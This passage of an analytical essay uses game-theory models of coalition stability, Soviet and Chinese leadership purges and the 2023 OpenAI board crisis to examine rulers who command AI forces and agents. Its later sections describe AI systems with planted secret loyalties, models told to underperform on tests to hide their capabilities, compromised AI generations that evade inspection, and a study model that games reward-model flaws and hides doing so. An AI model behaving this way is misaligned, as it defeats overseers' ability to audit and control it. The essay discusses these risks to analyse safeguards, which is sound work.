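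The plotters could not just vote Beria out, since his men guarded them. Khrushchev approached the others separately and did not tell them all the same thing. He gave up on Kliment Voroshilov when Voroshilov began by praising Beria. Mikoyan seems to have agreed only to move Beria to the oil ministry, which was all that a draft of Malenkov's speech for the meeting proposed. On 26 June, officers under Marshal Georgy Zhukov and General Kirill Moskalenko waited in a nearby room, then walked in and arrested Beria during a Presidium session. Some of those present apparently thought they were witnessing a military coup.

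Zhukov had drawn Moscow's military commander, a supporter of Beria, away from the city by suggesting an exercise. Tank divisions entered the city, and soldiers surrounded the police buildings. Beria's colleagues had him tried in secret and shot that December.

The result matches the example's prediction. Twenty died, and the weaker members removed Ten, who could not make himself harmless by being generous. But in the example, Three, Four and Five win with their own power, whereas Malenkov said in 1957 that he and Khrushchev had been "without power or means" and had relied on the generals. One marshal had already turned them down. A count of the brigades inside the Presidium would have left out the force that settled the matter. The members also did not reach a common view of what would happen next, because some of them did not know what they were joining.

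The party's written rules did not protect Beria. Under them, only a two-thirds vote of the Central Committee could remove him from it, and every member had the right to attend discussions of his own conduct. His colleagues kept him in a bunker instead, partly because he could have told the Central Committee about their own crimes. The rules also encouraged secrecy, because the party had banned factions since 1921 and leaders who openly gathered votes against a colleague would have given him grounds to accuse them of factionalism first.

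### Appeals to the Central Committee in 1957 and 1964

The group that removed Beria later split. Malenkov lost the premiership in 1955, and on 18 June 1957 seven of the Presidium's 11 full members, including Malenkov, Molotov and Kaganovich, voted to dismiss Khrushchev as party leader.

Khrushchev refused to go, arguing that only the Central Committee, which had more than 130 full members, could dismiss him. He had promoted many of those members. Those already in Moscow demanded a meeting, and Zhukov, by then minister of defence, used military aircraft to bring in others from the provinces. The Central Committee supported Khrushchev and expelled Malenkov, Molotov and Kaganovich. Zhukov became a full member of the Presidium, but a minister with enough power to rescue Khrushchev could also remove him, and Khrushchev dismissed him four months later.

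In October 1964 the plotters against Khrushchev made sure that he could not turn to the Central Committee to save him, as he had in 1957. Leonid Brezhnev and Nikolai Podgorny had spent months sounding out its members, and they had recruited Vladimir Semichastny, the head of the KGB. They recalled Khrushchev from a holiday on the Black Sea, criticised him for two days in the Presidium, and then put his removal to a Central Committee that already supported them. He did not resist. *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion* describes the KGB's part in his removal as decisive.

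A wider committee could overrule a majority at the top, but only if its members could reach the meeting and the army or police let them hold it. Beria was already in custody when the Central Committee discussed him. The army helped Khrushchev in 1957, but neither the army nor the police backed him in 1964.

The losers of power struggles also began to survive. Molotov became ambassador to Mongolia, Malenkov went to manage a power station in Kazakhstan, and Khrushchev received a pension. A ruler who expects to be pensioned off if he loses has less reason to use force to stay in power, and his colleagues have less reason to fear that he will. After 1964 the leaders agreed that no one should again be both party leader and premier. Brezhnev still gradually became dominant, but he executed none of his colleagues before he died in office in 1982.

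### The Gang of Four and collective leadership in China

When Mao Zedong died on 9 September 1976, the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body, had four surviving members. Two, Zhang Chunqiao and Wang Hongwen, belonged to the radical faction later known as the Gang of Four, along with Mao's widow Jiang Qing and the propagandist Yao Wenyuan. The other two were Hua Guofeng, the premier, and Marshal Ye Jianying, the minister of defence.

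On 6 October Hua and Ye summoned Zhang and Wang to what they said was a meeting about the publication of Mao's works. Wang Dongxing, who commanded the leaders' guard unit, had joined the plot, and his soldiers arrested the two men as each arrived. They arrested Jiang and Yao the same night. Wu De, then the party chief in Beijing, recalled that the plotters had discussed a Central Committee vote but thought they might lose it. The rest of the Politburo approved the arrests afterwards. In Moscow in 1953, too, the men who controlled the guards had acted before consulting the committee.

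Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged twice, displaced Hua by 1981, and the party wrote rules intended to prevent another Mao. Guidelines adopted in 1980 called for collective decisions and condemned the cult of personality. The party abolished the post of chairman in 1982, and a new state constitution limited the president and premier to two consecutive five-year terms. Around the turn of the century, the party also adopted an informal retirement age for senior leaders.

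These rules were weak from the beginning because the term limit applied to the presidency, a largely ceremonial office, but not to the general secretary of the party or the chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Deng never became general secretary, yet he and other party elders brought down two men who did, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989. The transfers of power in 2002 and 2012 were more orderly, though Jiang Zemin stayed chairman of the military commission for nearly two years after giving up the party leadership. For about two decades, leaders could expect to retire safely and their successors to wait their turn. It is hard to know how much of this came from the rules and how much from the lack of a leader strong enough to break them.

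Xi Jinping, general secretary since 2012, broke several party norms. Former members of the Standing Committee had been treated as immune from prosecution since the trial of Mao's allies, but in 2015 a court sentenced one of them, Zhou Yongkang, to life imprisonment. The legislature abolished the presidential term limit in 2018. In 2022 Xi began a third term as general secretary without naming a successor, and he kept General Zhang Youxia on the military commission at the age of 72, well past the usual retirement age.

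### Removals from the Central Military Commission

The commission had seven members after the party congress of 2022. Five have since fallen.

| Member | Position | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | Remains |
| Zhang Youxia | Vice-chairman | Removed from the state commission in August 2026 and expelled from the party in September |
| He Weidong | Vice-chairman | Expelled from the party in October 2025 |
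| Li Shangfu | Defence minister in 2023 | Dismissed in October 2023 and expelled from the party in June 2024 |
| Liu Zhenli | Head of the joint staff | Removed and expelled together with Zhang Youxia |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Suspended in November 2024, removed in June 2025 and expelled that October |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of military discipline | Vice-chairman since October 2025 |

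The Defence Ministry announced on 24 January 2026 that it was investigating Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, and the legislature voted them off the state military commission on 28 August, according to Mahmud's *China removes 2 top generals from highest military body* (2026). Xinhua's official notice, *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), dates their expulsion from the party and the military to 21 September. The party and the state formally have separate military commissions, but the members are the same. After the August vote, the official websites of both listed only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, according to ABC Color's *China formaliza la salida de dos altos mandos del órgano dirigente militar* (2026).

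The Central Committee met from 26 to 29 October 2026 and left the empty seats unfilled. The Indian Express' *Why India should observe China's Fifth Plenum* (2026) reports that the meeting confirmed the expulsion of 33 officials, including Zhang Youxia and Liu. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) says 162 full members and 117 alternates attended, so about a quarter of the 376 chosen at the 2022 congress were missing. Of the 44 military officers who became full members in 2022, only two still have their seats, according to The Tribune's *Displeased by spotty obedience, Xi continues culling party leaders* (2026). The meeting promoted one of them, Zhang Shengmin, to the Politburo.

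China's leadership extends beyond Xi Jinping and Zhang Shengmin. The Politburo has 22 members, and officers outside the Central Military Commission still command the troops. Zhang made his career investigating other officers and has no army of his own, so his partnership with Xi has little in common with that of Octavian and Antony, who each led armies.

### Insecurity or control

The official explanation is corruption and disloyalty. According to CNA's *China expels generals accused of graft from Communist Party* (2026), Xinhua mentioned "exceptionally large sums of money". Mahmud reports that the army's newspaper also accused the two generals of undermining Xi's authority. Both charges could be true, but corruption is common enough in the Chinese army that it cannot by itself explain why these men fell when they did.

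Some analysts see the purges as a sign that Xi is insecure. The commentator Chen Pokong, quoted in The Tribune's *CCP expels 33 Central Committee members as Xi Jinping's purge deepens*, attributes the vacancies to unresolved struggles at the top and thinks that Xi's control of the army is weakening. The quotation comes from the Epoch Times, which is strongly hostile to the party, so it deserves caution. A Japanese commentary, HeadTopics' *中共軍トップ5人が粛清、指導体制麻痺で空席が相次ぐ*, argues that Mao and Deng also purged powerful officers but quickly replaced them, whereas Xi has left the posts empty. It also finds that a party decision published on 1 November revived phrases such as "collective leadership", which had fallen out of use under Xi, and suggests that this might be a concession in return for another term.

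Others think Xi can purge whomever he likes because nobody can stop him. The Indian Express opinion article *In the name of discipline, Xi has centralised power further* argues that he prefers an understaffed command to one he considers corrupt or inefficient, and sees no point in vetting new members a year before the 2027 congress reshuffles everyone. Those purged include two former heads of the office that serves as Xi's military secretariat. The article adds that when officials are all busy protecting themselves, they rarely report mistakes to their superiors.

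These readings can be reconciled, since one is mainly about Xi's motives and the other about his colleagues' ability to resist. Zhang Youxia was China's most senior officer, and seven months passed between the announcement of his investigation and his formal removal, yet outsiders saw no allies act to defend him. In terms of Svolik's model, Xi seems to have passed the point at which his allies can credibly threaten him. Such a ruler may still be afraid. Officers who dare not disagree with him all act loyal, so he learns less from their behaviour and may respond by investigating more of them.

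The vacancies fit either reading. A concession that reduced Xi's power, such as naming a successor or giving a rival's ally a senior command, would be better evidence of weakness, but none had appeared by early November 2026. Outsiders would also be unlikely to hear of a plot that failed quietly.

Neither reading helps much in predicting what will happen after Xi, who is 73. Beria's colleagues arrested him 16 weeks after Stalin's death, and the Gang of Four were arrested less than four weeks after Mao's.

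## Several rulers who each command AI forces

Suppose three people govern a country together, and each commands robots and drones that obey nobody else. Predictions about such a government are inferred from models and cases that involved human troops.

Writers on AI have raised the question but done little to answer it. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of AI development, a small oversight committee controls the most advanced AI. The head of the leading AI company is only one of its members, according to AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. A comment on the AI Futures Project blog lists a power struggle inside such a committee as a scenario still to explore. In an interview published by Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, also mentions possible power struggles between factions at the top of a company that has replaced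 its staff with loyal AI.

The models of expulsion and power-sharing can take the question further, because AI would change several things they depend on.

### Power that doubles in months

Armies usually grow slowly because a general has to recruit, train and house soldiers, and his colleagues can watch him do it. Davidson and colleagues think AI could remove both the delay and the visibility. They argue that systems from a single AI project could do more intellectual work on weapons in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and that machines could then build the weapons without human workers who might report them.

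In the expulsion model, the junta {3, 4, 5} holds together partly because no general has more than half of the 12 brigades. Suppose the brigades are now machines. Five's force doubles every six months, and the other two double every eight. After t months, Five has 5 × 2^(t/6) brigades and his colleagues have 7 × 2^(t/8) between them. Five overtakes them when

2^(t/24) > 7/5,

which happens after about 11.7 months. He can then expel both colleagues without anyone's help.

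The table tracks the three forces. Its last two columns use Polborn and Polborn's formula for uncertain fights, in which a higher α makes the stronger side more likely to win.

| Month | Three | Four | Five | Five's share of all brigades | Chance that Three and Four together beat Five, α = 2 | The same chance, α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 42% | 66% | 94% |
| 6 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 10 | 46% | 58% | 79% |
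| 12 | 8.5 | 11.3 | 20 | 50% | 49% | 48% |
| 18 | 14.3 | 19.0 | 40 | 55% | 41% | 19% |

Three and Four gain brigades every month, but their chance of defeating Five keeps falling, so if they are ever going to fight him, they should do it now.

Four has the clearer reason to act, because he would be the stronger partner once Five was gone. Three used to refuse such a plot, because refusing gave him a quarter of the benefits for as long as the trio lasted. Refusing now gives him a slightly shrinking share for less than a year, which in total is worth about as much as six months of the 43 per cent he would receive in a pair with Four. If the plot is sure to succeed, Three should join it as long as he expects Four to leave him alone for more than six months.

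In the strict version of the model, Four would expel Three within a week of their attack on Five. But Four could earn Three's trust by giving him half a brigade before the attack. Each would then have 3.5 brigades, so neither could expel the other, and their forces would stay equal because they grow at the same rate. They would also have to divide the machines captured from Five equally. The original model rules out such transfers, though Three and Four would have reason to make one even if nobody's force were growing. Transfers may be easier with machines, since a brigade of soldiers might not accept a new commander.

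The date when Five overtakes Three and Four also depends heavily on how fast his force doubles, which they can only estimate. If it doubles every five months instead of six, he overtakes them after six and a half months, but if it doubles every seven, he needs 27 months. A cautious partner might plan for the earliest date and attack a colleague who would have been no danger for another two years.

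Five could make this worse by hiding his progress. Davidson and colleagues point out that nobody currently has to disclose what an AI model used only inside a company can do, and that a leader could tell a loyal model to perform badly on tests. He could instead give away some of his brigades. By month 24 he would have 80 against his colleagues' 56, so he would need to hand over more than 12 to fall back below half of the total. Davidson and colleagues similarly recommend that AI companies share their capabilities with several independent parties so that no small group has exclusive access. Five's colleagues would still have to believe that he had shared everything.

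### When brigades are a poor measure

The expulsion model assumes that everyone outside a plot resists it, so the plotters need a majority. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains why human coups often succeed with much less support. Soldiers don't want to kill one another and want to be on the winning side, so a small force that seizes the radio station and appears to have won may meet no resistance. He draws on *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh's book on military coups.

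Machines loyal to separate rulers would not change sides because of a radio broadcast. The number of brigades each ruler commands should therefore be a better guide to power than it was in Sicily, where Lepidus lost 22 legions to defection within days. But Davidson describes how 10 per cent of a country's AI forces would be enough to seize power if they were secretly loyal to one person and the other 90 per cent were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. Under that design, even Three could seize power from Four and Five if he alone had got around the restriction.

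Polborn and Polborn's results for high values of α suggest that more predictable fighting would not necessarily bring peace. Fear of a ruinous war can keep two rulers at peace, but AI might weaken that fear. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) speculates that the first project to build AI far beyond human ability might disarm every other military power without bloodshed. A ruler who could do that to his partner could expect to win the country undamaged.

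### Allies without forces of their own

In Boix and Svolik's model, a ruler with a large enough personal share of power is safe even if every ally revolts. A president could gain that much power without attacking anyone if he replaced the garrisons with machines he commands. His ministers might keep their titles, salaries and seats on the council, but they could no longer punish him for breaking his word.

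An ally with his own AI forces can still threaten the ruler as long as he can run, repair and update them without the ruler's permission. If several rulers use the same supplier, their forces could also share a weakness, and whoever found it first could take them over. Davidson and colleagues warn that if one AI project designs most of a country's military systems in a hurry, it may reuse the same software throughout, so that a few flaws would let a hacker take over most of the systems.

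Paine's model describes the danger of arming an ally. AI might reduce that danger if developers could build a force that would defend one province and refuse to leave it, which no commander can promise about human troops. The ruler arming the ally would need to know that nobody could remove the restriction with a software update.

Partners may lose information as well as force. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models a company board that advises the chief executive but can also dismiss him. To get good advice, he has to tell the directors what is going on, and they can use what they learn to judge him. If AI can advise him privately, he has less reason to tell them anything.

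Ferreira writes in a summary for ECGI, a corporate-governance institute, that AI makes chief executives less dependent on their boards. In the model, firms respond by making their boards less independent, so that the chief executive will talk to the directors again. The directors then monitor him less closely and dismiss him less often. He also earns less, because his job is safer. Giving the board its own AI helps somewhat but does not restore an efficient level of monitoring.

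The result comes from a theory of companies, and there is no evidence yet about how boards have changed. But it is relevant to Boix and Svolik's councils, because a dictator may also share information partly to get advice. His allies could become poorly informed well before AI replaced them.

### OpenAI's board and staff in November 2023

A dispute at the AI company OpenAI shows on a small scale what might change when supporters are replaceable. OpenAI's board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the business. Confino (2023) reported in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that the board did not need the consent of investors, even Microsoft, to remove the chief executive.

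On Friday 17 November, the six-member board dismissed Altman. Four directors had voted to remove him and to demote Greg Brockman, the chairman, according to Wade and Bach (2023). By Monday afternoon, almost 95 per cent of the staff were threatening to resign unless the directors stepped down and brought Altman back, Bloomberg Law reported. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four, also signed the employees' letter. Early on Wednesday, the company announced an agreement to reinstate Altman, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *What turmoil over a CEO tells us about the future of AI*. Three directors whom Fortune (2024) describes as focused on the safety of advanced AI lost their seats.

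Four members of OpenAI's board failed to prevail over the other two, although they had enough votes under the board's rules, because the company was worth very little without the people who built its models. RealClearMarkets' *The OpenAI Power Struggle Has Implications Beyond OpenAI* (2023) says that the employees set a practical limit on the board's authority. They did so by threatening to leave, which Meng and colleagues call exit, and Microsoft had made the threat credible by offering them jobs.

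Investors as well as staff put pressure on the directors. Jonathan Guilford, a Reuters commentator quoted by Board Agenda (2023), argued that the board's power to shut down dangerous work failed because the board could not use it against investors in open revolt. Staff and investors wanted the same thing, so the case does not show whether either could have succeeded alone.

If AI systems had been able to do the employees' work, the result would have depended on whose instructions the systems followed. If they had obeyed the board, the directors could have let the staff leave and kept Altman out, unless the investors stopped them. If they had obeyed Altman personally, the four directors' resolution would have changed nothing in the company. If they had obeyed whoever was lawfully chief executive, each side would have tried to convince them that its candidate held the post.

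In 2023 OpenAI's staff protected the chief executive from his board. In a different dispute they might have protected the board from him, for example by refusing to work for him after the directors had dismissed him for good reason. If AI could replace the staff, they could not protect either side, and control of the AI systems would matter more than either side's popularity.

In a work-in-progress note on world government, Forethought considers what would happen if a private company built AI that matches human ability across the board. It thinks autocracy is likely if the AI is loyal to the chief executive. If the AI is loyal to the company's formal governance, the chief executive might still outwit the directors and largest shareholders, make a deal with them, or start ignoring them. Forethought also thinks a private company is less likely than a government project to end up ruling, because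 the state has far more force and could take the company over.

OpenAI's formal rules stayed in place after its crisis. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s New Board Members Are Now the Boss of Sam Altman* reported that the new directors could still overrule Altman on any decision, though they were much friendlier to him than the old board.

### When the population is no longer dangerous

If AI police and soldiers could defeat any uprising, rulers would no longer have fear of the population as a reason to cooperate. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) describes a small but serious risk that human-level AI will concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions. The effect on relations among rulers is inferred from older work on elites, such as Slater's study of protection pacts.

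The {3, 4, 5} example suggests that even a small risk of popular overthrow can deter attacks within the coalition. In Polborn and Polborn's model with α at 2, Four can expect 35 per cent of the benefits from joining Five in an attack on Three, compared with 33 per cent from peace. But if there is more than about a 3 per cent chance after each fight that the population overthrows whoever is left, Four would rather keep the peace. Five could still gain by attacking alone, but if the chance is above about 4 per cent, no attack would be worthwhile for anyone.

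Fear of a revolution can keep the rulers from fighting each other even if they think one is unlikely, because they would gain little from fighting and lose everything in a revolt. A ruler with much more to gain, such as Five after he has overtaken the others, would accept a larger risk of revolt.

AI's effect on the rulers' unity could reverse over time. People who lose their jobs to machines may become angrier before the police are strong enough to contain them. Rulers would then have good reason to stay together during the transition and less reason afterwards. In Rome, Antony and Octavian likewise turned on Lepidus only after defeating Caesar's assassins.

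A population that can't threaten the ruler also can't help an ally who rebels, so in Boix and Svolik's model a rebellion would need the support of more of the ruler's allies. This makes a single dominant ruler safer, but it protects three rulers with their own armies less, because they can fight one another without popular support.

A hostile foreign power, or AI systems that all three rulers distrusted, might replace the population as the common enemy that keeps them together. But a ruler may also hope to use such an enemy against his colleagues, as Zinoviev and Kamenev used Stalin against Trotsky.

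### Promises that machines could enforce

The changes described so far mostly make conflict more likely. The best reason to expect the opposite comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, where Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that AI could solve commitment problems. People who disagree about values could agree on a compromise and jointly design AI systems committed to it. If they gave those systems enough military power to enforce the compromise, nobody would need to trust anyone else's future intentions.

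Finnveden and colleagues call this idea speculative and apply it mainly to cooperation between nations, but it would suit a junta at least as well. Three, Four and Five could build a guardian that attacks whichever of them first moves against another. If it is strong enough and works as intended, Five's colleagues no longer fear his faster growth, so he has no reason to fear an early attack. Such a guardian would end conflict over who rules for as long as it lasted.

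This depends on all three binding themselves together. Before, the trio was stable only because its members could not make believable promises. If two of them can sign a binding pact first, neither has to worry about what his partner will do once the third is gone. The table shows how they would divide the benefits in proportion to their power.

| Ruling group | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
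| All three | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| Three and Four | 43% | 57% | Nothing |
| Three and Five | 38% | Nothing | 63% |
| Four and Five | Nothing | 44% | 56% |

Any two of the rulers together have more than half of the brigades, and both would be better off as a pair than in the trio. Three and Four would each rather ally with the other than with Five, so Five is the most likely victim. A technology that could end conflict among the three rulers would also make it safe for two of them to attack the third.

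If the rulers can enforce any contract, they also don't have to divide the benefits in proportion. Five could save himself by offering Four 60 per cent. Three could reply by offering Four 65 per cent, or by asking Five for only 30. No division is safe from this bidding, because two rulers can always do better by splitting the third's share. The bidding stops when two rulers sign an agreement they cannot undo, so each ruler has a reason to sign quickly and in secret.

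The three could promise at the start not to make separate pacts, but nothing would enforce that promise either. They would do better if no two of them could build a working guardian without the third, perhaps because the third ruler controlled the only factory that made its chips. A pact of two would also be less tempting if attacking were much harder than defending, so that seven brigades could not reliably beat five.

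A more limited agreement might be easier to reach. Finnveden and colleagues note that rulers could first make their institutions stable for a few decades and add to the agreement later. Forethought similarly recommends a temporary charter with a renegotiation date for an international AI project, as the countries behind the satellite organisation Intelsat agreed. But when power is shifting quickly, a temporary deal favours whoever is growing fastest. If Three, Four and Five agreed to keep the peace for two years and then meet again, Five would have 59 per cent of the brigades by the second meeting.

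### Checking, updating and interpreting the guardian

If all three rulers agree to build a guardian, someone still has to build it. Five is the obvious candidate if he has the best AI, but his colleagues should hesitate for the same reason. They would need to check that he had not made the guardian secretly loyal to himself. Davidson and colleagues say that auditors looking for secret loyalties need access to a model's internal workings and training data, and ideally to the code that trained it. They add that a company with a large technical lead may be the only organisation able to examine its own systems properly. Even with complete access to Five's system, Three and Four might not understand it well enough to detect a secret loyalty.

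One inspection would not be enough either. Finnveden and colleagues mention that governments might need to reorganise to examine essential AI systems continuously. The guardian would also have to keep up with the forces it restrained. If the rulers gave it 12 brigades and never improved it, Five's force would be larger within eight months. Whoever writes the guardian's updates could change its loyalties, but if nobody can update it, it becomes useless as the rulers' forces grow stronger.

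Someone must also decide what the agreement means. Suppose Five builds a thousand drones and calls them farm equipment, but Three calls them a breach. Forethought expects that the natural arrangement would be for an AI project's governing board to settle unclear cases and change the rules. In a group of three, the board is Three, Four and Five. If two votes are enough, two rulers can declare that the third has broken the agreement and have the guardian remove him lawfully. If decisions must be unanimous, Five can veto any finding against himself, much as the Chilean junta's unanimity rule protected Pinochet's position as president.

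The guardian could interpret the agreement itself, without asking the three rulers. That would remove the quarrel over votes, but it would give the final decision to a machine that none of them could overrule. They may not trust a machine with that power if they don't trust one another with it.

### Dividing control of military AI

Proposals to prevent AI-enabled coups usually try to keep any one person from commanding too many machines. Davidson and colleagues suggest passing orders to military AI through several officials or requiring several senior officials to approve them, and perhaps letting judges veto the orders. They also want armies to use AI from several independent companies, so that a secret loyalty in one company's product does not affect the whole force.

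These rules were designed mainly for democracies, where many people could share the approvals and other branches of government could object. The rules may work differently in a group of three. The table compares some ways of dividing the same machines, assuming that the rulers look ahead and the larger force always wins.

| Arrangement | Can two rulers expel the third? | Would the remaining two be safe from each other? |
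|---|---|---|
| Separate forces of 3, 4 and 5 | Yes | No, so no pair forms |
| Separate forces of exactly equal size | Yes | Yes |
| One shared force that obeys any two of the three | Yes | Yes, if it still needs two approvals |
| One shared force that obeys only all three | No | The question does not arise |

In the expulsion model, a coalition of three rulers is less stable when their forces are equal than when they are unequal, because any two could remove the third without becoming a danger to each other. Real forces would never be exactly equal, but coalitions of three rulers with nearly equal forces can also break up in Polborn and Polborn's model.

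The two-approval rule has a similar flaw. It stops a single ruler from seizing power, which is the danger Davidson and colleagues had in mind, but it lets any two order the whole force against the third. Requiring all three approvals prevents that, but it also lets one ruler stop the army from defending the country until he gets what he wants. The group would also need a rule for what happens to a dead member's approval. If his share of control passes to the other two, each of them has something to gain from his death.

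A judge with a veto could help protect one of three rulers from the other two, because he has no army and cannot form a pair with a ruler to divide the spoils. But two rulers might replace him with a friend. The veto protects the third ruler only if the AI forces would refuse orders from rulers who had replaced the judge improperly, and somebody has to define for those forces what counts as improper.

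Forethought suggests fixed voting shares for countries that run an AI project together, because a country might otherwise use new technology to increase its population very quickly and outvote the rest. It concedes that fixed shares may eventually look very unfair. If the three rulers had fixed votes of three, four and five, Five would always need a partner to pass anything, but after a year he would no longer need one to win a war. The votes would restrain him only if the AI forces obeyed the result of the vote rather than his orders.

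Even a well-designed division of AI forces covers only the machines the rulers know about. Davidson and colleagues want substantial government oversight of AI weapons research because a small group might otherwise build an army in secret. In a government of three, the overseers would be the people with the most to gain from building one.

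## One ruler served only by AI agents

Suppose one of the five generals has expelled the other four and replaced his officers, ministers and advisers with AI agents. Nobody left in his government could stage an ordinary coup. But he did not build the agents, and he still depends on them to tell him what is happening and to carry out his orders, as some earlier dictators depended on a very able minister.

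### Why dictators choose mediocre deputies

A dictator needs deputies who can detect plots and win wars, but such people are also good at plotting. Political scientists call this the *loyalty–competence trade-off*. Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, credits Egorov and Sonin with the first model of it in autocracies. Their 2011 article, *Dictators and Their Viziers*, concerns a chief minister who could betray his ruler to an outside enemy. A minister who judges threats accurately helps the ruler prepare for them, but he also knows when the enemy is likely to win and he would gain by changing sides.

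In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) build a larger theory on this idea. In each round the ruler is either vulnerable or safe, and he does not know which. A costly precaution would protect him in either case. His adviser sees a sign of danger or of safety, which is correct with probability θ, and reports to the ruler, but he can lie. If he hides a sign of danger and the danger is real, the ruler falls and the opponent pays the adviser a reward R. If the sign was wrong, the ruler survives, discovers the lie and punishes him. An honest adviser whose ruler survives receives a wage.

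Let q be the chance that the ruler is vulnerable, w the wage and π the punishment. An adviser who has seen a sign of danger will hide it if

R > w + [(1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ)] × (w + π).

The fraction is the odds that the sign is a false alarm. A good judge of danger is rarely wrong, so he runs little risk of punishment and will lie for a smaller reward.

The table applies the formula to an invented case. The ruler is vulnerable in one round out of five, and the punishment is four times the wage. The opponent's offers follow an exponential distribution with an average of three times the wage, so small offers are more common than large ones. The last row describes an AI adviser that gains nothing from any offer the opponent could make.

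| Adviser | How often he reads the danger correctly | Smallest reward for which he would lie | Ruler's chance of losing power in a round | Rounds in which the ruler pays for precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 60% | 14.3 times his wage | 8% | 44% |
| Competent | 80% | 6 times his wage | 6% | 28% |
| Brilliant | 95% | 2.1 times his wage | 11% | 11% |
| AI system that wants no reward | 95% | It never lies | 1% | 23% |

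The merely competent adviser is the safest of the three for the ruler. The mediocre one almost never lies, but he misses real dangers and raises many false alarms. The brilliant one lies about half the time when he sees danger.

Repression makes a ruler more likely to choose a less competent adviser. If he kills his defeated opponents, he faces fewer challenges later, but his reputation makes it dangerous for anyone who defeats him to let him live. With his life at stake, he worries more about betrayal and less about taking needless precautions, so he gives up competence for loyalty. Egorov and Sonin argue that even a perfectly rational dictator can end up in an "informational bubble", surrounded by loyal people who understand very little.

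In another outcome of the same model, rulers spare their rivals, expect the same treatment and can risk having better advisers. This happened in nineteenth-century Mexico, where 17 of the 54 leaders held office more than once.

As evidence of the bubble, Egorov and Sonin report that Vladimir Putin gave high government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards. Before invading Ukraine in 2022, he ignored military and foreign-policy experts who did not fully support the decision. Egorov and Sonin claim only that his inner circle failed to warn him, not that anyone betrayed him. They acknowledge that much of this evidence is anecdotal, and outsiders can't be sure what his advisers told him in private.

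Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja model a deputy who can seize power and would then need a deputy of his own. The model suggests that dictators usually pick someone moderately competent, as Stalin did with Molotov. A very able ruler can risk a very able deputy, as Kemal Atatürk did in Turkey with İsmet İnönü. A ruler who doubts he would win a power struggle may do without a deputy, like Idi Amin in Uganda, who often served as his own defence minister.

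According to the model's abstract, in the American Economic Association's *Models of Autocracy* (2026), competent deputies have a further motive for a coup because they would be better at preventing coups once they had taken over. The cases of Amin, Stalin and Atatürk illustrate the theory but do not test it.

### The case that AI removes the trade-off

The adviser in these models betrays his ruler only because somebody can offer him something he wants. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that most people want things besides their employer's success, such as survival, status or sex, but that developers who knew how to give AI systems particular goals could design an agent that wanted only what the ruler wanted. They could test it in many simulated situations, including high-stakes ones intended to bring out bad behaviour, and might even be able to read its thoughts.

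An agent that starts out loyal could still change as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest resetting agents to a well-tested state after tasks that do not need a long memory, and having other agents supervise the tasks that do. For an important or unfamiliar decision, the institution could start copies that had never been in service, brief them in different ways and let them discuss the question. A majority vote among many copies would cancel out random changes in their values. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift in these ways.

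If all this worked, the ruler could have a brilliant adviser without the usual danger. In the table, the AI adviser reads threats as well as the brilliant human does, but the ruler's chance of losing power in a round falls from 11 per cent to 1 per cent.

That advantage is large enough to tempt a ruler into using agents he does not fully trust. Suppose there is a 27 per cent chance that the AI adviser works for the opponent and hides every danger it sees. The ruler's risk in a single round is then about 6 per cent, the same as with the safest human adviser. Over ten rounds, the risk is 31 per cent with the AI and 47 per cent with the human, because the human adviser may receive a tempting offer in any round, while an AI adviser that starts loyal stays loyal.

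The example covers only bad advice, and a disloyal system that also commanded the army could do much more damage. But the example shows why a frightened dictator might adopt AI agents long before anyone could prove they were loyal.

### Whoever builds and maintains the agents

Even open loyalty to one person is hard to specify. Davidson and colleagues describe combat robots that a government trains to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. A lone dictator could tell his agents to ignore the law, but they would still need to know what counts as an order from him. He might give contradictory orders or shout something in anger, and a rival might imitate his voice.

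Secret loyalties are more dangerous to the ruler. Davidson and colleagues think an executive at a leading AI project is most likely to plant one, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary might also do so. In 2025 they judged that planting one in a prominent AI system unnoticed would be very difficult, because it took a great deal of technical work and the deception developers could train into a model at the time was easy to discover. It would become easier if AI systems did the development work, because few people would be watching.

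One compromised generation of AI systems could also build the same loyalty into the next. A ruler who inspects his army's AI when he buys it may therefore be too late, if the systems that designed it were already loyal to someone else and worked hard to make sure it would pass inspection.

If only one engineer could maintain the agents, that engineer would be like the single irreplaceable supporter in selectorate theory, who can demand almost everything the ruler has. The ruler could hire other engineers to check the first one's work, but anyone good enough to find a hidden loyalty is probably good enough to plant one, so the loyalty–competence trade-off would apply to the engineers. The ruler could also have AI systems do the checking, but then he would have to trust those systems.

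If the ruler refused all updates to his agents, that would not remove a loyalty they already had, and they would fall behind his rivals' systems, as the three rulers' guardian would. Finnveden and colleagues mention that a very conservative institution could halt technological progress altogether to keep its values stable, but only a ruler with no serious competitors anywhere could do that safely.

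### How well auditors find hidden objectives

Researchers have tested whether people can find a hidden objective in a model that somebody else trained. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic taught a language model about supposed flaws in the automated systems that score a model's answers during training, then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model learned to do whatever it believed would score well, even when this made its answers worse for the user, and to avoid admitting that it did this.

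Four teams that did not know the objective then had three days to investigate. Three found it, using methods that included searching the training data, trying to provoke revealing answers and examining the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective.

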